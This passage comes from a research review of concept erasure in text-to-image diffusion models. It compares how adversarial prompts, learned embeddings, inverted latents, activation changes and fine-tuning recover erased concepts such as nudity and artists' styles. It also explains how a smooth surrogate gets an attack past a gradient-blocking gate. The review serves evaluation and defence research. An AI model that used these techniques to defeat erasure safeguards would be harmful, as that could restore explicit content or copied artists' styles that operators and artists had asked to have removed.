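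The MMA-Diffusion column gives another reason for doubt. An attacker with the weights can do everything that one without them can, including reusing prepared prompts. Yet against TRuST, the prepared MMA-Diffusion prompts succeed five times as often as UnlearnDiffAtk. The attacks start from different prompts, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests that the white-box searches aren't finding the best prompts available. The pattern is stronger for SalUn, which would look almost immune if tested only with P4D. P4D succeeds 1.3% of the time, while both attacks that never use the edited model succeed more than 20% of the time.

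TRuST might hinder the attacker's search for prompts that work. The CSR variant trains the model's noise prediction for the concept to respond less to small changes in the selected weights. An attacker needs a different gradient, the response to small changes in the prompt, but both gradients depend on the same attention layers. The success rates alone don't show whether TRuST has removed the prompts that work or made them harder to find by following gradients. The comparison also omits CCE, which did well against AdvUnlearn.

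(The description of CIP also leaves a gap. Its loss counts the weights above the threshold, and a count stays the same under tiny changes to the weights, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. CIP must rely on some smooth substitute for the count, or else the term that protects other images does all the training.)

### Removing directions and training on difficult noise

SubDefense, from the researchers who developed SubAttack, takes the embeddings found by that attack and removes their directions from the token embeddings. With directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ of length 1, a token's vector $v$ becomes

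$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v \cdot u_i)\, u_i.$$

No sum of the new vectors can point along any of the removed directions, so the embeddings that SubAttack found no longer work. But SubAttack works by removing one direction and searching again. If that search succeeds, removing one direction didn't remove the concept, and removing five might not either. An adapted test would have to run a new search on the projected vocabulary, continuing from where the defence stopped, because reusing the old embeddings would only confirm that the projection had been applied correctly.

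Removing more directions can also affect words that were not meant to be erased. If the vector for "tower" shares a direction with the church embeddings, the projection shortens it too. Projecting only the vocabulary embeddings would not stop an attacker who supplies an embedding directly, so the model would have to project every incoming vector.

Adaptive noise sampling, published in September 2026, focuses on the random noise pattern from which generation starts. The same prompt can produce the erased concept from one pattern and not from another, and training on randomly drawn patterns may seldom include the ones that produce the concept. The method deliberately trains on those patterns, which lowered ESD's ASR from 76.4% to 23.3%. This is close to AdvUnlearn's 21.1%, but the two figures come from different tests.

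Because this defence is meant to withstand difficult initial noise, an adapted attack should search over the noise as well as the prompt. UnlearnDiffAtk normally keeps the seed that belongs to each prompt, but a real user can change it. If every new seed gave an independent 23.3% chance of success, five seeds would give a 73% chance. The real figure should be lower, because the seeds for one prompt are not independent and some prompts may fail on all of them.

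### When a defence blocks the search

Semantic Surgery edits the prompt's embedding and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It estimates whether the prompt contains the target concept and, if so, removes the concept's contribution. Its reported attack success rate is 0%, but a hard gate can produce such a score just by leaving the attack without a usable gradient.

A simplified gate shows how. Let $a$ be the strength of the target concept in the prompt's embedding. The gate removes the concept completely when $a$ is at least 0.6 and does nothing below that. The strength that reaches the image model is

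$$h(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \ge 0.6, \\ a & \text{if } a < 0.6. \end{cases}$$

A plain request for a church might have $a = 0.9$, which the gate blocks completely, so $h$ is zero. Because $h$ stays zero under small changes to $a$, a gradient attack that starts there gets a zero gradient in every direction that changes $a$, and so no signal to weaken the request. Yet a prompt with $a = 0.59$ would pass the gate with almost two-thirds of the original strength, which may be enough to draw a church, and the attack would have a 0% success rate despite this working prompt nearby.

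Research on image classifiers has known this problem since at least 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned that obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security. The usual answer is to adapt the attack to the defence. For the simplified gate, the attacker could use a smooth switch during the search:

$$\tilde h(a) = a\left[1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - 0.6)/0.1}}\right].$$

At $a = 0.9$, the smooth switch has a slope of about −0.36, so the search can now use the gradient to lower $a$ and let more of the concept through. The switch only guides the search, so an attack should count as successful only if the final prompt works against the real gate.

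A fair test of Semantic Surgery would also penalise prompts that the gate detects, to steer the search towards prompts that pass the gate and still produce the target. It would include methods that need no gradients, such as random text and descriptions that avoid the target's name, with the same number of attempts. If these succeed more often than the gradient attack, the gradient attack missed prompts that work. If all of them fail even with many more attempts, the 0% ASR is much stronger evidence of robustness. The test must also measure the gate's effect on ordinary prompts, because a gate that always fires would achieve a 0% ASR but ruin requests for anything resembling a church.

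Even a gate that passes this test gives protection only while it stays in place. It is extra code in front of an unchanged model, so users of an open model can remove it, as they could remove Stable Diffusion's original filter. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the gate in place. The adapted test would be useful in that case because it would measure how often a person who knows the defence, but can't switch it off, still gets the erased concept.

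## What a recovered concept shows about the model

When an attack brings back an erased concept, researchers usually conclude that the edit suppressed the concept without removing it, as Deng and colleagues do in their summary of recent work. This is often right, but some attacks supply a good deal of information about the concept, so the resulting image may depend as much on the attack as on the model.

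### Three meanings of success

People who call an edit successful may mean any of three things:

- Ordinary prompts rarely produce the concept.
- None of the tested attacks produces it reliably.
- The model has lost the ability to produce it.

Each claim is stronger than the one before, and even the weakest is sometimes false of unlearned models. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 of 4,000 images from standard unlearning methods still contained the erased concept, although the prompts were ordinary and only the starting noise varied. This kind of failure refutes all three claims. A successful attack, however, can leave the weakest claim intact. For example, SubAttack usually succeeded against an ESD model that seldom generated a church when prompted for one directly.

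Failed attacks can't establish the strongest claim, which also needs a more exact definition. Taken literally, the claim would be false of any model that can reproduce an input picture. *TILDE* (George and Murata, 2026) gives a better standard, which is comparison with a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. By that standard, an edit has removed zebras if the unlearned model draws them no more readily than a model that never saw one. A model trained without zebras might still draw something like one when asked for a horse with black and white stripes, so unlearning doesn't have to remove that ability.

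### Where the information could come from

The argument "the concept came back, so the edit never removed it" has three premises:

1. The attack made the unlearned model produce the concept.
2. The attack did not itself supply the information needed to draw it.
3. Whatever the attack did not supply must have come from the model.

Together, the premises imply that the edited model still held information about the concept. The edit may still have removed some of it, since an attack may need only part of the information in the original model. Most of the doubt concerns the second premise. The first depends on the detector, and the third is hard to dispute.

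A rough calculation shows how much outside information each kind of input can carry. Choosing one token from CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 takes 15.6 bits, so five adversarial tokens carry at most 78 bits. That is enough to select something the model can already draw, but far too little to describe what a church looks like. A learned embedding has 768 numbers, or about 12,000 bits at 16-bit precision. A latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 numbers, or about 262,000 bits (32 kilobytes) at the same precision, which is enough for a small compressed photograph. These are upper limits, and an attack may use much less.

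| How the concept returns | What comes from outside | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, new starting noise | The concept's name | The edit fails even in ordinary use |
| Concept arithmetic or adversarial text | A few words | The model probably still holds the concept |
| Rounding of the weights | Nothing | The unlearned weights still held the concept |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | Nothing, if the data really is unrelated | The unlearned weights still held the concept |
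| Learned embedding | Numbers fitted to example pictures | Unclear without a control |
| Inverted latent | Numbers computed from a picture | Unclear without a control |
| Change to internal activations | Directions taken from the original model | Unclear without a control |
| Adapter trained on examples | Many weights fitted to pictures | Little by itself |

Even a text prompt can supply a concept by describing its parts, as "striped horse" does for a zebra. This is less of a concern with UnlearnDiffAtk, because the few tokens it adds seldom amount to a description.

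### The same attack on a model that never saw the concept

To test whether a recovered concept came from the unlearned model or from the attack, researchers can run the same attack on a model that never trained on the concept. Suppose an embedding attack produces churches in 80% of attempts on the unlearned model. If it succeeds in only 5% of attempts on the never-trained model, nearly all of its success depends on what the unlearned model kept. If it succeeds in 75%, the attack itself can supply the church, and the 80% rate is almost no evidence of how well the edit worked.

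A limited search found one study with such a control, though it was designed for a different purpose. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has to see paintings before it can learn an artist's style. They trained a model with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 9 million photographs, after filtering out pictures that contained art. In a manual check of 10,000 images, the filter reduced the number containing artwork from 315 to about 70. They also replaced the CLIP text encoder with BERT, a model trained only on text, because CLIP had learned from pictures of art.

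Ren and colleagues then tried textual inversion, the technique behind CCE, with paintings by Van Gogh. It brought out his style in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not in the photograph-only model. This supports the second premise for embedding attacks, because in this test the learned word could not add a style that the model lacked.

The evidence is thin, though, because Ren and colleagues show example images for one artist and give no success rates. Their model was also trained on far less data than Stable Diffusion and has a different text encoder, so textual inversion may work badly on it in general. Inverting something the model did know, such as a particular building, would have settled that. They did teach the model a particular barn from seven photographs, but by changing its weights rather than by textual inversion. Results for styles may also not hold for objects, because a model that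 has seen castles and houses might need little help to draw a church.

Adapters gave the opposite result. Ren and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists, and the photograph-only model then imitated the styles well. It scored 0.34 on an automatic measure of style similarity, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name, and 76% of survey participants preferred its version of the style. So an erased style that returns after someone trains an adapter on a few paintings may be newly learned.

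The compute required helps explain why this control is so rare. Ren and colleagues needed 11,432 GPU-hours for their comparatively small model, whereas an ESD edit takes minutes. To use less compute, researchers could teach a copy of Stable Diffusion an object that no model has seen, such as a newly designed toy, then erase that concept and attack both the unlearned copy and the original. A concept added so late may be easier to erase than one learned during the main training, but the comparison would at least show how much of a concept each attack can supply by itself.

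### Blocked guidance and lowered likelihood

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) proposes two accounts of what an edit does. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt "zebra" no longer steers toward zebras, but the model would still assign a high probability to a picture of one. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers toward zebras, but the model now assigns such pictures a low probability and generates something similar, perhaps a horse. Avoidance suppresses the concept, and inputs that bypass the blocked guidance should recover it.

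The tests covered seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three artistic styles. The methods included ESD, UCE, STEREO, RECE (which repeatedly finds and erases embeddings that bring the concept back) and plain gradient ascent on pictures of the target. The task-vector method fine-tunes the model to produce more of the target and then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

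They probed each model with textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk. They also had the original model carry out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and let the unlearned model finish the picture. Another probe added extra random noise after every step so that generation could depart from its usual path. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object, and its last column gives the share in which it recognised other objects.

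| Method | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Added noise | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
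| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The methods score almost the same on plain prompts but differ more on the probes. The paper's main finding is that the three methods that best resist textual inversion also do worst on unrelated objects. General damage can't explain all of their resistance. If gradient ascent had only made UCE's images worse in proportion to the last column, textual inversion would still succeed about 50% of the time, but it succeeds 0.6% of the time.

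The comparison is also a partial control. If the learned word or the half-finished picture supplied the whole object, it would work on every model, but it fails on the one edited by gradient ascent. The results for UCE and ESD therefore depend at least partly on what those models retained. The control is only partial because gradient ascent may have damaged the model's ability to use such inputs at all.

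STEREO shows why a single probe isn't enough. It resists textual inversion well, but when the original model runs the first 10 steps and STEREO completes the picture, the erased object appears 21% of the time. The unfinished picture may already contain much of the object's outline when STEREO takes over.

Lu and colleagues also blanked out the centre of a picture of the target and had each model fill the gap. The classification rates are of little use here because the classifier was given the whole picture, and the gap covers only 19% of it. Even the model edited by gradient ascent scored 62%, against 78% for the original. The researchers also used CLIP to compare the filled area alone with the concept's name. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7. The task-vector model still restored recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, although it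 had withstood textual inversion.

The noise probe is attractive because random noise contains nothing about churches. But Lu and colleagues made 24 images per prompt and let CLIP pick the one closest to the target, so part of the gain may come from the number of attempts. For ESD-u, two standard samplers that add a moderate amount of noise already reached 13% to 14%, while the usual deterministic sampler produced the target close to 0% of the time. If those rates don't also depend on picking the best of several images, merely changing a common setting brings back part of the concept. (Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that noise can recover an erased concept, but it assumes that the edited model has kept some trace of it.)

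Finally, Lu and colleagues increased the strength of each edit step by step and looked at what the model generated instead of the target. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to produce one consistent substitute, as expected if they make the target less likely to be generated, while ESD produced more varied images. Lu and colleagues don't treat the division between removal and avoidance as absolute, since the task-vector method and STEREO look like removal under some probes and avoidance under others.

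### Working backwards from a picture

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) took pictures of erased concepts and used diffusion inversion, which runs the denoising process backwards, to find the starting noise from which an unlearned model would generate each picture. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Every unlearned model reproduced the pictures closely, with an average peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of how exactly two images match) of at least 25 decibels.

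Close copies alone prove little. A deterministic sampler approximately follows an equation that works in both directions. If it followed the equation exactly, every picture would have a starting point in every model, whatever the model had trained on. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore also measured how typical the starting points are of the random noise a model normally receives:

$$d = \frac{D(E, N)}{D(R, N)}.$$

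Here $E$, $R$ and $N$ are distributions of the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less likely noise. $E$ comes from pictures of the erased concept, $R$ from everyday photographs and $N$ from random noise. $D$ is the distance between two distributions. A value near 1 means that pictures of churches are no less likely under the model than other pictures. Successful removal should give a high value.

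The highest value was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many edited models scored about the same as the original. Even 2.49 reflects a smaller difference than it suggests. In the paper's illustration of that value, the averages are 23,200 for random noise, 24,900 for everyday pictures and 25,900 for the erased concept. The gaps from random noise are 1,700 and 2,700, a ratio of 1.6. The measure apparently uses squared distances, because the square of that ratio is about 2.5.

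The starting points that Rusanovsky and colleagues call likely are likely only in comparison with those of other inverted pictures. The negative log-likelihood of random noise averages about 23,300, with a standard deviation of about 90. For a model from which EraseDiff had erased nudity, the starting points averaged about 24,400 for nude pictures and 24,900 for everyday ones. Both are more than ten standard deviations from the average for random noise, so no user would hit on them by chance. Here $d$ is below 1 because the edit made the starting points of everyday pictures even less likely than those of nude ones. Rusanovsky and colleagues read such values as a sign that something is wrong with the model.

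They also looked for several starting points for the same picture, beginning each search from an unrelated photograph. For each of five pictures per concept, they found at least ten starting points that were far apart, and they suggest that erasing a concept completely may be intractable. But they supplied the target picture for every search, so the result shows that there are many ways to encode that picture and doesn't establish that the model has many separate memories of the concept.

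One test of whether inversion can reproduce any image, whatever the model has learned, used a picture of a church cut into small squares and shuffled. Inverting it with a model from which churches had been erased gave a reconstruction of only 15 decibels, and its starting point was less typical than that of the intact church (23,890 against 23,050). So inversion doesn't reproduce all images equally well. But a shuffled picture is unlike any photograph, so an ordinary object that the model had never seen would be a better comparison.

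*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* describes M-ErasureBench as a benchmark that combines text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents. This range makes an edit that resists only text prompts less likely to score well. But the inputs differ greatly in how much information about the concept they can supply themselves, so averaging the results would mix strong and weak evidence that the model kept the concept.

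### Changing the model's internal activity

Other researchers change the numbers that pass between the network's layers, without altering the prompt or the weights. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent those numbers as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

They start with pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene, and record how each feature responds in the original and the unlearned model. They pick 30 features, ten in each of three layers, whose response to the target has weakened most relative to its usual strength and consistency. They then add the original model's response on these features to the unlearned model's activity at every denoising step. If $h$ is the activity of a layer, the change is

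$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the same for every prompt and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

Shi and colleagues tried six erasure methods on thirteen concepts. In 67 of the 78 combinations, erasure worked well enough on plain prompts for them to test recovery. The table gives the average detection rates for one of their two ways of choosing layers. Without any change, the unlearned models had a detection rate of about 0%.

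| What they changed | Objects | Styles | Characters and logos | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected features of the target | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% |
| Average difference between the paired prompts, without feature selection | 20% | 37% | 4% | 18% |
| Features of a different concept | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Random features | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Extra noise during sampling, one attempt | 9% | 0% | 2% | 9% |

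The low rates for random features and for other concepts show that not every disturbance brings the target back. The last row also suggests that much of the noise probe's success comes from repeated attempts, although the concepts and methods differ from those of Lu and colleagues.

These controls don't rule out that the added features supply the target. The features come from the original model, and Shi and colleagues found that adding them can make the unlearned model draw the target even when the prompt doesn't mention it. They say that how much information remains after erasure is unresolved. A model never trained on the target would be hard to use as a control, because a separately trained network has its own internal coordinates and a direction copied from Stable Diffusion would have no meaning there.

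New tests also gave weaker results. For cats erased with UCE, the detection rate was 76% in the main experiments. When Shi and colleagues fixed the settings in advance and used new scenes, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for random features. In a sample of 20 images, human raters judged that 10 showed both the cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. In a small test on the newer FLUX model, the detector found cats in 11 of 48 images, compared with 8 of 48 for random features, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the apparent recoveries contained cat fur but no cat.

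### Recovery without an attacker

Erased concepts can also return when nobody is trying to bring them back. Developers often fine-tune open models for new purposes, and *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows Van Gogh's style returning after fine-tuning on unrelated data. If the data contains nothing about the concept, this is better evidence of suppression than most attacks can offer. But data that seems unrelated may still teach the concept. Everyday photographs may include a church in the background, and other artists' paintings could teach a model about brushwork. Running the same fine-tuning on a model never trained on the concept would also test for this.

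One possible reason that fine-tuning on unrelated data can undo an edit is that the edit also made other images slightly worse. Fine-tuning improves those images, and the easiest way to do so may be to move the weights back toward their original values. If so, an edit with few side effects would leave less to repair, but it might also be small enough for other changes to the weights to overwrite it, as rounding can.

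The 2026 paper proposes to block weight changes that are likely to revive the concept. It identifies these changes from prompts for things that look similar to the target, and projects the fine-tuning gradients so that training avoids them. This seems to work only if whoever does the fine-tuning cooperates, so it could keep a careful developer from reviving the concept by accident but wouldn't stop someone who wants it back.

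In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned on the erased concept itself. They generated variations of a few example images by blending their inverted latents, then trained an adapter on the result. This raised the nudity detection rate on ordinary prompts from 20% to 68% for ESD and from 9% to 25% for MACE, but left ScissorHands at 0%. They call quickly reversible erasure short-term forgetting and slower recovery long-term forgetting.

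The adapters of Ren and colleagues show why this distinction needs a baseline. A model can learn a new concept from a few examples, so fast recovery is evidence of retained knowledge only if a model never trained on the concept takes longer to learn it. Slow recovery is ambiguous too. ScissorHands raised the model's FID from 17 to 129, and a model that draws everything badly will probably also relearn nudity slowly.

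### When suppression is enough

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the concept is still in the weights. A company that runs an image generator for schools mainly wants ordinary requests not to produce nudity. Its users can only type prompts, and the company can check every finished picture. It needs an edit that works across many prompts and random seeds on the version it runs, including after any quantisation and later fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues' results for unrelated objects suggest that stronger erasure could make the product worse.

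Suppressing a concept isn't enough to make the weights safe to publish, because a single person who finds an embedding or trains an adapter that recovers it can share the file. Nor is it enough for deleting protected material. If an artist asks a developer to remove what the model learned from her paintings from its weights, the developer would have to show that the model behaves like one that never trained on them, not just that a prompt no longer works.

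Even removing her work completely from the published model might not protect her style. Ren and colleagues point out that keeping art out of the training data may not be enough if a style can be copied from a few reference images. Anyone with the weights and a couple of dozen of her paintings could probably teach the model to imitate her again.
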